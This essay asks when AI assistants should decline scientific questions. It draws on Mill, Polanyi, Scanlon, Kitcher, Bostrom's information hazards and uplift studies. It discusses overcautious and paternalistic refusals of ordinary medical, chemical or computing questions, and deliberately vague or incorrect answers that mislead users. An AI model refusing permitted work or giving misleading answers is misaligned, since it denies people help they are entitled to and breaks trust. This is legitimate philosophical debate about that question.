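# Should some scientific questions be off-limits to AI assistance?

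## What would it mean to put a question off-limits to AI?

Artificial intelligence systems such as Anthropic's Claude answer scientific questions for anyone who asks, and they have begun to find answers that no person had found before. Nearly all of those answers are harmless. A few could help someone build a weapon or read other people's encrypted messages, so companies and governments have begun to limit the help these systems give. The usual method is a *refusal*, in which the system declines to answer, either because the model has learned to decline or because a separate filter blocks the request.

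The idea that people should leave some things unknown is much older than computers. Scholars use the term *forbidden knowledge* for knowledge that people are told not to seek or share because of how they would obtain it or the effects it would have. In *The Presumptions of Science*, the biologist Robert Sinsheimer (1978) preferred the word "inopportune" and asked whether some knowledge, gained at the wrong stage of a society's development, could damage human welfare and even prove "fatal to the further accumulation of knowledge". His concern was therefore partly about timing, since a discovery that is dangerous now might be safe once defences exist.

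### Five places to draw a line

Putting a question off-limits can mean restricting asking it, funding work on it, using certain methods to study it, publishing the answer, or helping other people find it. These restrictions differ greatly, even for a harmless mathematical question such as whether there is a fast way to factor large numbers.

To factor a number is to find the smaller numbers that multiply together to make it. Multiplying 19 by 23 is easy, but starting from 437 and working back to 19 and 23 takes a while, to use an example from the Internet Society's *Not the Encryption Apocalypse…Yet*. For numbers hundreds of digits long the difference in effort becomes enormous, and RSA, an encryption method that dates from 1977, depends on it. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) recounts how Peter Shor found a fast factoring method in 1994. Shor's method needs a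 quantum computer, however, and according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) nobody has yet built one that could run it. For ordinary computers, no one has published a fast method. ("Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of digits, which mathematicians call polynomial time.)

| Where the limit falls | What it might look like for factoring | What it leaves open |
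|---|---|---|
| Asking | A university tells its mathematicians to stop working on the problem | Mathematicians elsewhere carry on |
| Funding | A government agency stops paying for the work | Anyone with other money, or with paper and a pencil, carries on |
| Methods | A court forbids tests on keys that protect real bank accounts | Researchers test on numbers they have made up themselves |
| Publishing | A laboratory finds a fast method and keeps it secret | The laboratory still has the method, and others may find it too |
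| Helping | A company trains its AI system to decline requests for help | People read the literature, ask a colleague or use another system |

In two cases from late 2026, the limits fell in different places. Louis-Martin Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, openly posted a computer-checked proof about how quickly a number $N$ can be factored without random choices. The best earlier bound on the number of steps grew roughly as the fifth root of $N$, while Rousseau's grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of $N$. That is a large theoretical advance, though it still falls short of polynomial time. Five weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), whose unreleased models had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography, defended the testing and continued it, but withheld the methods and said they were strengthening safeguards against their models helping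 with new attacks.

An argument against one kind of limit may therefore not apply to another. Someone can believe that no government should ever forbid a question and still think a company may decline to help a stranger answer it. The classic defence of free inquiry, which goes back to John Stuart Mill, applies most directly to asking and publishing, and extending it to a duty to help requires further argument.

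### Means and ends

Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011), in *Forbidden Knowledge*, found two kinds of forbidden knowledge in the scholarly literature. Some knowledge is off-limits because people could obtain it only by unacceptable means, and Nazi experiments on prisoners are the standard example. Other knowledge is considered dangerous in itself, and weapons of mass destruction are a standard example. In older versions of this second idea, the knowledge is dangerous because it would give human beings powers that belong to God. *The production of forbidden knowledge* (2015) adds a secular version, in which the danger is to the social order.

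An objection to means no longer applies once someone finds an acceptable way to get the same answer. If biologists could derive embryonic stem cells without destroying embryos, people who object only to the destruction would have no remaining objection. A better method doesn't resolve an objection to consequences, because the trouble lies in the answer. This makes *dual-use research*, whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, especially difficult, since a single finding often serves both. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a survey of AI in scientific discovery, notes that science has always had this dual character and predicts that AI will intensify it.

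Most law that touches research regulates means. Rules on human subjects, laboratory animals and hazardous materials govern where, when and how scientists work, but leave them free to find out whatever they can within those limits. American free-speech law similarly lets governments regulate the time and place of speech far more easily than its content. Some laws do restrict ends, including bans on human cloning and long-standing controls on nuclear weapons technology. But legislators who write such laws have to describe knowledge that does not yet exist, and they do it badly. After the birth of the cloned sheep Dolly, legislators in five American states proposed bans on human cloning that did not cover the technique used to produce her and appeared to outlaw identical twins.

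An AI system applies a limit on ends when it refuses to help because of the effects the answer would have. Legislatures have mostly avoided such limits, but private companies now routinely write them.

### The limits scientists already keep

Scientists, too, avoid some questions because of the consequences, usually without a law requiring it. There is little evidence on how they do this. Some of it comes from interviews that the sociologist Joanna Kempner conducted in 2002 and 2003 with 41 researchers, mostly from top-ranked American university departments. They included microbiologists, neuroscientists, sociologists and people who study drug and alcohol use. Kempner, Perlis and Merz (2005) reported the first results in *Science*. The team had planned a survey but dropped it after pilot interviews because few researchers could easily recall deciding not to pursue something.

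When asked about principles, most of the 41 researchers accepted limits on how research is done but not on what it finds. Thirty-six agreed that a journal editor should reject a paper whose data came from unethical methods, and 37 disagreed that an editor should reject one whose results would clash with society's norms. Their answers to broader statements were less consistent. Twenty-eight agreed that scientists should seek and report the truth regardless of its ethical, legal, moral and social implications, and 23 agreed that society has the right to limit what scientists study and how, so at least ten must have agreed with both.

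The respondents were more cautious in practice than in principle. In the longer analysis by Kempner and colleagues, 39 per cent said that they or their colleagues had declined to pursue or publish something because it went against their discipline's accepted dogmas. Nearly half felt constrained by formal rules, but informal constraints affected them more. They learned these from cautionary tales about colleagues whose work had caused a scandal. One drug researcher's group never studied paying cocaine users to stay off the drug, although the researcher believed that it worked very well, because everyone could picture the story on the front page of the local newspaper. Another respondent recalled a member of Congress who held up an entire budget until the National Institutes of Health agreed not to fund a study of marijuana and sexual behaviour, though nobody had forbidden the research itself.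 One respondent cited a rule that most people would welcome: "every microbiologist knows not to make a more virulent pathogen."

The sample was small, the team chose contentious fields on purpose, and the interviews are more than twenty years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about scientists in general. The finding about how informal limits work is more durable. Such limits can protect the public from a dangerous germ, but they can also suppress a useful treatment for addiction, and outsiders can't easily tell which is happening. Kempner, Perlis and Merz point out that formal rules are at least fairly visible and open to political change, whereas informal ones leave few traces. A company's refusals could resemble either kind, depending largely on whether it publishes the rules behind them.

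Kempner and colleagues cite the ethicist Deborah Johnson's argument that people who restrict knowledge always decide with partial knowledge. In the story of Eden, the authority that forbids the fruit knows exactly what the fruit does, but human beings have no all-knowing authority to consult. They cannot foresee everything a discovery would lead to, including the benefits they would give up by forbidding it. Johnson also denies that science without such limits would be neutral, because choosing which knowledge to produce is already a choice of values. In Johnson's view, arguing over what to forbid distracts from the larger matter of who sets the direction of research and how.

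Johnson's argument is strong against closing a whole line of open research, where nobody can say what will turn up. It is much weaker against refusing to provide a known recipe for a known poison, because everyone involved has a good idea of what the answer would do. The argument also applies to the decision to go ahead with research, since people make that decision with partial knowledge too. It does not settle whether wrongly stopping or wrongly going ahead would be worse, which depends on weighing the risks.

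### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) supplied much of the vocabulary for the modern discussion. An *information hazard* is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. The definition excludes lies and mistakes, which do harm of their own. Bostrom catalogues ways in which knowledge can cause harm, but leaves open how common or serious these harms are and how they compare with the benefits of the same knowledge. A medical textbook, for example, may contain many information hazards and still be well worth publishing.

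Bostrom distinguishes information hazards by the form the information takes. A *data hazard* consists of specific details that create a risk if they get out, such as the alarm code of a particular house. An *idea hazard* is a general idea that creates a risk even without details. For example, the idea that people's holiday photographs reveal which houses are empty may be all a competent burglar needs. An *attention hazard* arises when someone points to a fact that was already available, as when a newspaper mentions that one jeweller on the high street has no alarm. This creates a risk because a person who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and pointing one out saves them the search.

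This last kind shows why refusing can make sense even when, as critics often object, the information is already public. A short list of the facts that matter is more dangerous than the same facts scattered over a thousand papers, and AI systems are good at compiling such lists.

Secrecy has its own hazards. Bostrom notes that showing something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. A laboratory that announced a fast factoring method but kept the details secret would contain the data hazard while creating an idea hazard, because rivals would know the search was worth their time. Clumsy suppression also draws attention to what it hides. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. AI refusals carry a small version of this problem, since someone who sees a system answer ninety-nine questions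 and decline the hundredth has reason to think the last one is sensitive.

### What AI changes

Libraries and search engines already spread information of every kind, but an AI system can also supply skill. A user whose experiment fails can describe the failure to an AI system and ask what went wrong, which they cannot do with a book or web page. *Uplift* measures how much better someone does at a harmful task with AI than with the other sources they could use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes uplift studies as comparing people who have an AI system with people who have a baseline such as internet access alone. The baseline is essential because a model that only repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook. Running or publishing an uplift study on weapons could break national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons,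 so researchers often test harmless tasks that call for similar skills.

Skill also matters for a reason that follows from Kempner's interviews. A microbiologist learns the field's techniques and unwritten rules at the same time and from the same people. Someone who uses an AI system can learn the techniques without ever meeting anyone who would pass on the rules.

AI systems can also make the discovery themselves. An unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, solved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. AI Frontiers notes that most such results change little in daily life, but a few open problems, such as whether public-key encryption is secure at all, have large practical consequences. When a company's own system does the research,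 the five points of restriction merge, because the company picks the question, pays for the computing, chooses the methods and holds the answer. For people outside the company, a refusal is an inconvenience to an expert who could do the work unaided, but it comes close to a ban on the question for someone who could never have found the answer alone.

Machine discovery also leaves people less time to think. Rousseau wrote up the factoring proof within a day after the results it built on appeared, before there was a human-readable explanation of those results. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI systems able to generate new knowledge rapidly could make the spread of dangerous information irreversible. It also reports the reply from advocates of open access, who say that restriction concentrates power and that wide access may speed the discovery of countermeasures.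 Open access to a single finding could bring both the irreversible spread and the benefits its advocates describe.

The last change is scale. The limits that Kempner studied were local. University ethics boards interpreted the same rules differently, and an American researcher who thought it unwise to study controlled drinking among alcoholics knew that colleagues abroad did so all the time. If people in one place drew the line badly, people elsewhere could correct it. An AI company's rule applies to millions of users at once, so whether it protects people or obstructs research, it does so everywhere. This effect is somewhat weaker because companies' rules differ, and because anyone can download and run *open-weight models*, which their makers can't withdraw or monitor. Those alternatives are as useful to a person with bad intentions as to a frustrated student.

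This leaves a narrower question: when, if ever, should an AI decline to help with a scientific question because of what the answer would make possible? An AI that declines still leaves the person free to ask the question and to look for help elsewhere. This excludes refusals over how the research would be done, such as refusing to help with an experiment on people who have not consented, and refusals because the AI would probably get the answer wrong. A "scientific question" can be one that nobody has answered or one with a settled answer that this particular user lacks, and a good reason for declining one kind may be a poor reason for declining the other.

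## What is the case for free inquiry?

The best-known defence of free discussion is *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Its second chapter gives four reasons to let people state any opinion. A suppressed opinion may be true, and anyone who denies this claims to be infallible. Even a mistaken opinion often contains part of the truth, which people discover only by debating opposing opinions. If the accepted opinion is the whole truth, people who never hear it challenged will hold it as a prejudice, without knowing the grounds for it. In time they may also forget what it means and keep repeating it without letting it affect how they live.

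Mill argued that governments may levy taxes and fight wars without being certain they are right, but may not suppress opinions, even ones they have good reason to think false and harmful. In his view, people may act on a belief that has survived every attempt to refute it, but they may not stop further attempts, because their confidence in the belief depends on those attempts. He thought this was true even of Newton's physics. The beliefs we have most reason to accept, he wrote, rest on "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded".

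Scholars disagree about how directly Mill had science in mind. *Two Millian Arguments* (Eigi, 2012) cites Alan Ryan's view that scientific ideas were not Mill's main concern and Helen Longino's view that Mill meant to include them. It also discusses Philip Kitcher's reading, on which Mill defends above all each person's freedom to pursue their own idea of a good life, a freedom that can count against some research.

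Mill's four arguments fit dangerous technical knowledge rather badly. A company that refuses to explain how to make a poison does so because the method works. The first two arguments have little force in such a case, since nobody is protecting an error. The other two have slightly more, because a chemistry student who learns that two substances must never be mixed, but not why, holds the rule as a kind of prejudice.

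Mill anticipated a censor who appeals to harm instead of falsehood. Some Victorians argued that certain religious beliefs were too useful to society to be attacked, whether or not they were true. Mill replied that the usefulness of an opinion is itself a matter of opinion, and needs open discussion as much as its truth does. The same goes for an AI company's judgement that an answer is dangerous. Critics must be free to say that the company has exaggerated, and to do that they need to know its rules. But it doesn't follow that the company must give everyone the method so they can check the danger themselves.

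Mill came closest to the problem of dangerous help when he discussed the sale of poisons in the book's last chapter. He thought the state could rightly ban poisons if people used them only for murder. But poisons also have innocent uses, and a general power to prevent crime is easy to abuse, because almost any legitimate freedom makes some crime easier. Requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale would make poisons expensive for honest buyers and sometimes impossible to get. Mill preferred a register in which the seller recorded the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. Anyone could still buy poison, but a poisoner would find it harder to escape detection. Mill was discussing the sale of a substance, though, and instructions for making a poison fall somewhere between a substance and an opinion.

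### Discovery without a plan

In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) defended scientists' freedom to choose their own problems. He imagines a team trying to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. If the helpers divide up the pieces and work separately, few of the pieces will fit together. If each helper works alone on a complete set, the team will do little better than its best member. They do far better working on one puzzle in sight of each other, because each piece someone places shows the others what they can do next. A supervisor who directed every move would reduce the team's ability to that of one person. Published results let scientists coordinate as the helpers do, by showing them what others have found.

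Polanyi saw an attempt to direct science centrally fail. In 1945 the committee that distributed government money to British universities asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to list neglected subjects that deserved support. Polanyi sat on the chemistry panel and thought its list vague and trivial. It proposed a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody at Manchester, where Polanyi was professor of physical chemistry, ever brought the proposal to Polanyi's notice. This is only one episode, and Polanyi deliberately left aside the large amount of research that companies and governments do direct. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes the warnings about outside influence seriously but argues that Polanyi's main conclusions should be more moderate.

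Even if it is right, Polanyi's argument is about steering science towards chosen discoveries. Polanyi accepted that an authority can close a field, as the Soviet Union did with genetics for a quarter of a century. An authority can "kill or mutilate the advance of science", Polanyi wrote, but it cannot shape it. A narrow rule against helping with weapons puts a few questions off-limits and leaves scientists free to pursue the rest. It could still leave an important gap in knowledge, and a broader rule would be more likely to do so.

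Polanyi's "republic of science" was not open to everybody. Journals reject papers that seem implausible, and few laboratories of the time would have accepted a student of extrasensory perception. Polanyi thought science needed this discipline even though it sometimes suppressed good work. His argument therefore supports independence for trained scientists whose peers judge their results, but gives much less support to a member of the public who wants an AI system's help. It also counts against a company that keeps its AI system's discoveries to itself, since other scientists can't build on them.

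Polanyi's other argument is that nobody can predict which results will matter. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on the BBC's *Brains Trust* about possible technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of any, although the theory was forty years old. Within months the first atomic bomb exploded, releasing energy in accordance with Einstein's equation. Polanyi concluded that Einstein could not have taken such consequences into account, and that nobody can sensibly guide basic research by its expected uses.

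The example is awkward for a defender of free inquiry, because the use that nobody on the programme foresaw was a weapon. Research can have unforeseen harms as well as unforeseen benefits, so its unpredictability supports freedom only if the benefits usually outweigh the harms. The history of medicine and electricity gives that premise some support, but a good average is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster large enough to cancel the gains.

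Prediction also gets easier as research approaches a use. Polanyi noted that a dozen or more major discoveries separated relativity from the bomb. By January 1945 the physicists at Los Alamos knew what they were building, even if outsiders did not. Like Deborah Johnson's argument about partial knowledge, the argument from unpredictability therefore defends inquiry into basic questions much better than work on the last few steps towards a weapon.

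### A human right to science

International law gives free inquiry a more formal basis. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. It also commits governments to respect the freedom that scientific research requires. In *General comment No. 25* (2020), the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the treaty, interprets the article as giving people a right to take part in science as well as to receive its products. On this reading, the right belongs to amateurs as much as to professionals.

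A government may restrict the right only by law and for the general welfare. It must choose the least restrictive measure that would work, and the burdens must not outweigh the benefits. Limits on the content of research need a stronger justification than rules that protect human research subjects. The Committee supports precaution where the science is uncertain, but applies it more readily to the use of results than to research itself. It criticises drug treaties that made some substances harder to study by classifying them as medically worthless on weak evidence. Its example is cannabis, which can treat certain kinds of epilepsy.

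A narrow law against supplying instructions for a mass-casualty weapon could probably pass this test. A law that stopped AI systems from discussing viruses would probably fail, because a narrower one would achieve the same purpose. So the right to science allows some restrictions, but the burden of proof is on whoever wants them.

The right is harder to apply to a company. The treaty binds governments, and the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, has signed but never ratified it. But the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights says governments must stop private bodies from interfering with the right, for example by preventing access to knowledge. It is unclear whether a company prevents access when its system merely declines to explain something, and the Committee was writing before hundreds of millions of people used such systems. The Committee also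 wanted laws requiring large technology companies to carry out human rights due diligence, which means identifying and preventing harm their activities might do to people's rights. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre, in *artificial intelligence (AI)*, describes a UN report of June 2026 that makes due diligence central to governments' duties throughout the life of an AI system.

### Sharing results

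The basic case for open science is that it lets other people find mistakes in a result and prepare for its misuse.

Longino, a philosopher of science, describes how openness exposes mistakes. Scientists need background assumptions to connect data to hypotheses, and people rarely notice assumptions that everyone around them shares, but colleagues with different assumptions can. As Eigi explains, Longino thinks a research community can produce objective knowledge only if it has public places for criticism, shared standards for judging it, a habit of responding to it, and enough equality that criticism from less powerful members counts. Secrecy and private ownership of results prevent this criticism.

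Openness also helps people build defences. Chinese scientists published the genome of a new coronavirus in January 2020, and developers abroad began designing vaccines within days. Engineers can't repair a software flaw until they know about it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for continued research into code-breaking, with careful disclosure.

Both benefits begin only once a result exists, so they give a laboratory much more reason to share a finding than to look for one. If nobody ever works out a new way to make a toxin, there is no method for others to correct and no need for a defence against it. Justifying the investigation also requires assuming that someone else will probably make the discovery anyway, so defenders should make it first. That is often plausible for a flaw in software that millions of people already use, but much less so for a pathogen that doesn't exist in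 nature and that nobody else is trying to create.

The argument for sharing is weaker when defences are slow. A company can sometimes repair software in a day, but testing and distributing a vaccine takes months even in an emergency. An AI system serves open science well when it helps people read, check and criticise published research, but helping an inexperienced person carry out a dangerous procedure adds almost nothing to criticism or defence.

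### Thinking for oneself

Some defenders of free inquiry care less about what society learns than about how inquiry affects the person doing it. They value *epistemic autonomy*, a person's ability to form beliefs through their own inquiry and judgement. Mill compared the mind to a muscle that grows stronger only with use, and thought people who adopt an opinion without seeing the grounds for it may weaken their own reason.

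If someone who can get any answer instantly is copying instead of understanding, that could be an argument against asking an AI system anything. *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy* (Bracker and van Woudenberg, 2026) takes up this worry and rejects the ideal of a thinker who relies only on themselves. It describes four typical features of autonomy: working things out oneself, trusting others for good reasons, forming beliefs in a way that doesn't bypass one's own abilities, and believing conscientiously. A person can have each of these to varying degrees.

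The same tool can affect two people's autonomy very differently. Bracker and van Woudenberg imagine a nine-year-old called Agnes who has very little autonomy when she uses Grammarly, a program that corrects writing. A professional editor, also called Agnes, keeps nearly all of hers when she uses the same program, presumably because she can tell a good correction from a bad one.

If autonomy comes in degrees, a refusal damages some people's autonomy more than others'. A toxicologist who could have checked an AI system's answer against other knowledge loses useful evidence, while a beginner who would have copied the answer without understanding it loses information but not much autonomy. This makes rules hard to write, because the people who can judge an answer best are often also the people who could do the most with it.

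How a system refuses also matters. Someone who gets a plain refusal knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere, but a deliberately vague or incorrect answer leaves them trusting the system without good reason, which directly damages one of the four features. Autonomy gives companies a strong reason to be open about refusing, but only a moderate reason to avoid refusing, because the people a weapon might injure or kill also have autonomy to lose.

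### Reasons and means

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon used the idea of autonomy to argue for a limit on government. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 21: Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"*, teaching notes on his 1972 article, a government is legitimate only if citizens can accept its authority while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. Such citizens have to decide for themselves what to believe and how to weigh competing reasons, so they could not let the government withhold arguments on the ground that they might find them convincing.

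Scanlon derived from this what he called the Millian Principle, which excludes two justifications for restricting speech by law. A government may not restrict speech on the grounds that it would give its audience false beliefs. Nor may it restrict speech on the grounds that audience members would later commit harmful acts, if the speech contributed only by making them think the acts worth committing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* describes the theory as a constraint on what the state may legitimately do, which is different from a right that each speaker holds.

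Scanlon applied the principle to a misanthropic inventor who discovers an easy way for anyone to make nerve gas at home. Scanlon thought the government may stop the inventor from handing out the recipe on leaflets, just as it may stop the inventor from handing out the gas, because either would give ordinary people a drastic new power to hurt each other. A political or religious pamphlet might cause just as many deaths by persuading its readers to start a civil war, but Scanlon held that those deaths would not justify banning it. Readers of the pamphlet decide for themselves what to do about the reasons it gives, whereas the recipe supplies people with "the means to do what they wanted to do anyway".

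Scanlon's theory of free speech suits AI systems better than most because it rests on the audience's interest in hearing things rather than the speaker's interest in saying them, so it can be applied without deciding whether a machine has a right to speak.

Some of an AI system's answers are clearly reasons, such as an argument that nuclear deterrence is immoral, and others are clearly means, such as help with a failed step in making a weapon. Many are harder to classify. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of telling a bank robber that a particular bank has poor security. That could be a reason to choose the bank or a means of robbing it. Scientific facts are often like this, because learning that something is feasible can make a person both more willing and more able to try it.

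People can usually form a judgement from a general explanation, but carrying something out takes detail. A voter deciding whether the government should fund research on dangerous viruses needs to know what such viruses can do and how often laboratories have had accidents, but has no use for quantities, temperatures or the order of the steps. Someone who has already decided to do harm gains no new ability from an argument that the harm would be justified, but gains a great deal from a working procedure. The line between reasons and means therefore often falls within a single topic, and a user can cross it one question at a time in a conversation with an AI system.

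By this test, Scanlon's principle does not rule out most refusals to give weapons instructions. Those refusals may still be unwise, since a permissible restriction can do more harm than good. Scanlon later revised the theory, and in *Comment on Shiffrin's Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech* (2011) he observes that even supporters of free speech disagree about exactly which values it protects. The principle applies to governments. A company that won't write political arguments does not violate it, but a government would if it ordered the company to refuse because the arguments might persuade people.

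### Protecting the user and protecting others

People who object to AI refusals often call them paternalistic, and sometimes they are right. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, defines *epistemic paternalism* as interfering with a person's inquiry, without consulting them, for their epistemic benefit, such as helping them reach true beliefs. Courts do this when they keep a defendant's earlier convictions from a jury, because jurors who know about them tend to judge the facts less accurately. Simpson accepts the practice in such cases, where everyone knows in advance which question the jury has to answer.

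Most inquiries can change direction. Simpson imagines a well-read visitor to a library who overhears someone looking for books about the Vietnam War and hides an unreliable one. This might help, but the reader may become more interested in the battles a parent fought in, or in war photography, and the hidden book might have been a good place to start. The visitor can't know this without asking. An AI system, unlike the visitor, can easily ask what the user wants to find out and then warn them about a weak source, so withholding information for the user's own good is especially hard to defend.

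Explaining how to make a weapon would improve the user's understanding of chemistry, but a company refuses in order to protect other people. To distinguish this motive from epistemic paternalism, one can ask whether the company would still refuse a user who was certain to understand the answer. If it would, the refusal isn't epistemic paternalism, and Simpson's objections do not apply. A company that withholds a finding because users might misinterpret it and then treat others badly has both motives. Under Scanlon's principle, a government could not use that justification for a legal ban.

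Some answers mainly endanger the person who asks, such as advice about a risky experiment at home. Withholding them is ordinary paternalism, most of which Mill opposed. He thought a bystander may pull someone back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, because they don't want to fall into the river. But when harm is possible rather than certain, he thought a competent adult should get a warning and then make their own choice. He added that people who are free to take a risk must also be free to seek advice about it.

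### Freedom to inquire and a claim to help

A company can reply to all these arguments that its refusals do not restrict anyone's freedom. If a chemist refuses to help a neighbour with an experiment, the neighbour may still read books, ask someone else or try it alone. People have a strong claim not to be stopped from inquiring, but no general claim to an assistant. Mill similarly separated the question of whether government should restrain people from the question of whether it should help them, and said that the second did not strictly belong to the subject of liberty.

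This reply works well for one chemist among thousands, but less well if AI systems become the normal way to find things out. People may stop learning how to search the scientific literature, and libraries and search engines may come to depend on the same few models. Bracker and van Woudenberg describe "autonomy self-deception", in which people keep believing in their own competence while becoming dependent on a tool. Such people may not realize that they no longer know how to work without the system until it refuses to help. And if a handful of companies adopt similar rules, asking elsewhere may not help.

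Mill argued that a tax meant to discourage drinking works as a ban on anyone too poor to pay it, and so is justifiable only if a ban would be. An AI system's refusal similarly makes an answer harder to get, and someone with no training and no other source may be unable to get it at all. The more people there are in that position, the closer a company's refusal comes to a prohibition and the stronger the justification it needs. The overall burden on honest users depends on how often systems refuse them, which researchers can measure.

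Even then, people could reasonably claim only access to general scientific help on fair terms, much as the public can use a library that keeps a few manuscripts locked away. A company with that much control over access would owe its users clear rules and good reasons for refusing ordinary questions about medicine, chemistry or computing. It could still withhold the inventor's recipe, because a government could justifiably ban it outright.

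## Can a question be wrong to pursue because of whom the answer would hurt?

A claim that one group of people is naturally less intelligent than another can do harm once enough people believe it, because teachers, employers and governments may start to treat the group worse. A recipe for nerve gas, by contrast, harms people only when somebody follows it. Under Scanlon's principle, a government may not ban speech because of harm that comes from people believing it. Scientists still have to decide whether to do the research, and AI companies have to decide whether their systems should help.

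The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues in a chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that some research of this kind is wrong. He objects to research that probably won't settle its question but that society will treat as having settled it. His argument doesn't assume that the unwelcome answer is true, and he sets aside the harder case of a true discovery that would destroy some people's sense of their own worth.

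### Kitcher's argument

Kitcher imagines a society in which one group has markedly worse lives than most people, partly because people used to think its members naturally inferior. Hardly anyone now says so in public, but traces of the belief survive. Scientists then propose to test whether members of the group are naturally less suited to some desirable role. Kitcher thinks they should leave the question alone if five conditions hold:

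- (a) Evidence of inferiority would partly revive the old belief, but evidence against it would do little to remove what is left.
- (b) A revival would make the group's lives worse, as governments cut programmes that help its members and people openly treat them as inferior. Without a further decline in the old belief, the research would bring them no noticeable benefit.
- (c) People generally give the claim of inferiority more credit than the evidence warrants.
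- (d) The evidence will very probably be indecisive, so that a careful judge would put the chance that the claim is true at about 50 per cent.
- (e) The public's bias is so strong that most people would take such evidence as near-proof of inferiority.

Kitcher calls the lopsided effect on people's lives a *political asymmetry* and the lopsided reading of the evidence an *epistemic asymmetry*.

Some invented numbers show how the two combine. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the evidence is indecisive and the public misreads it as proof of inferiority, a 10 per cent chance that it really supports inferiority, and a 10 per cent chance that it clearly refutes it. Belief in inferiority lowers the group's well-being by 10 units, and refutation doesn't raise it. The group then has a 90 per cent chance of losing 10 units, an expected loss of 9. If the public read indecisive evidence fairly,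 the group would lose only if the evidence really supported inferiority, and the expected loss would be 1. If, in addition, refutation raised the group's well-being by 10 units, the expected gain and loss would cancel out.

| Expected effect on the group | Refutation gains nothing | Refutation gains 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Public misreads indecisive evidence | −9 | −8 |
| Public reads indecisive evidence fairly | −1 | 0 |

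With these numbers, the misreading causes most of the harm. As long as it continues, a clear refutation would have to benefit the group by 90 units for the research to be worth the risk to them.

The sums cover only the group that is already worse off. Kitcher's moral premise is that people should not do things they can expect to make such a group's lives even worse. Under this premise, benefits to everyone else do not offset the loss. Someone who thinks large benefits to others can justify a small expected loss to a disadvantaged group will reject the conclusion even if all five conditions hold.

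Kitcher believes that some research on race, sex and inherited behaviour meets the conditions, and his strongest evidence is for the public's bias. He finds the same pattern from the nineteenth-century scientists who measured skulls to recent work on the inheritance of intelligence. People accept a claim of natural inferiority until somebody painstakingly shows that the evidence doesn't support it, and after a pause another version appears. He has less evidence for the political asymmetry. Books defending natural inequality usually outsell the replies, and the replies have not led governments to spend more on equal opportunity, but he concedes that establishing the effects on people's lives would take much detailed sociological work.

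### The objections he answers

One objection is that a scientific community that gives up some questions will gradually give up more, including valuable research. Kitcher replies that scientists can follow a narrow rule of abandoning a line of research only when its harm is clear and favoring free inquiry when in doubt. This works if people can agree on which cases are clear, but they disagree about this in group-difference research.

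Another objection is that the same reasoning would have stopped Galileo and Darwin. Kitcher answers that they contradicted what nearly everyone around them believed, so the bias of their time worked against them. A scientist who announces a racial difference in intelligence contradicts most academics but, in Kitcher's view, agrees with what many voters and officials privately suspect. Hicks's *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values* describes how *hereditarianism*, the attempt to explain racial inequality by innate biological differences, has spread openly among American conservatives since 2017. This supports Kitcher's claim about the bias, although the belief is no longer as private as he assumed.

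Some defenders of the research appeal to a duty to seek the truth or a right to free inquiry. Kitcher thinks the duty to protect people whose lives already go badly is much less controversial than any duty to seek truth, especially where the research is unlikely to produce knowledge and leaves plenty of room for error. He also points out that respecting a right can burden other people, and he denies that there can be a right to inquire when the burden falls unfairly on people who are already disadvantaged. Finally, he uses Mill's concern for personal freedom to argue against the research. He reasons that free debate is valuable because it helps people choose how to live, and that a debate about whether some people are inferior makes this choice harder for those people, much as racial abuse drives its victims out of a discussion.

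In *Why Scholars Won't Research Group Differences*, the philosopher Mark Mercer disputes the link between beliefs about group averages and harm. He argues that most people respond to the individual in front of them, and that fairness affects their behaviour much more than such beliefs do. He may be right about how people treat friends and neighbours. But Kitcher's main example of harm is a government that cuts a programme because it thinks the programme cannot work, and governments design programmes for groups of people they never meet.

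A more serious weakness is Kitcher's claim that any reading of the history that differs from his own shows the bias he has diagnosed. If disagreement with a premise counts as evidence for it, critics have no way to show that it is wrong. Mill's demand that people debate the usefulness of an opinion as freely as its truth applies here too. Scientists can't debate the size of the public's bias unless some of them are free to argue that it is small.

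### Why he opposes a ban

Kitcher argues that such research can be wrong, but he opposes banning it because a ban would strengthen the prejudice that makes the research harmful. If a white child asked why nobody may study racial differences in intelligence, the easy answer would be that everyone knows what scientists would find. Supporters of the research could also present themselves as Galileo's heirs. Kitcher doubts that withdrawing public funding would work any better, and worries that even explaining the harm, as his own book does, could strengthen the prejudice.

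That leaves the conscience of individual scientists, and Kitcher expects little from it. The scientists most attracted to the subject are the least likely to accept his premises, and they can win a large audience by defending an unpopular view. He ends by asking people to study when open debate leads towards the truth and when it doesn't. That is sensible, but it offers little guidance to a researcher who must decide this year.

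### Would it help if careful researchers stayed away?

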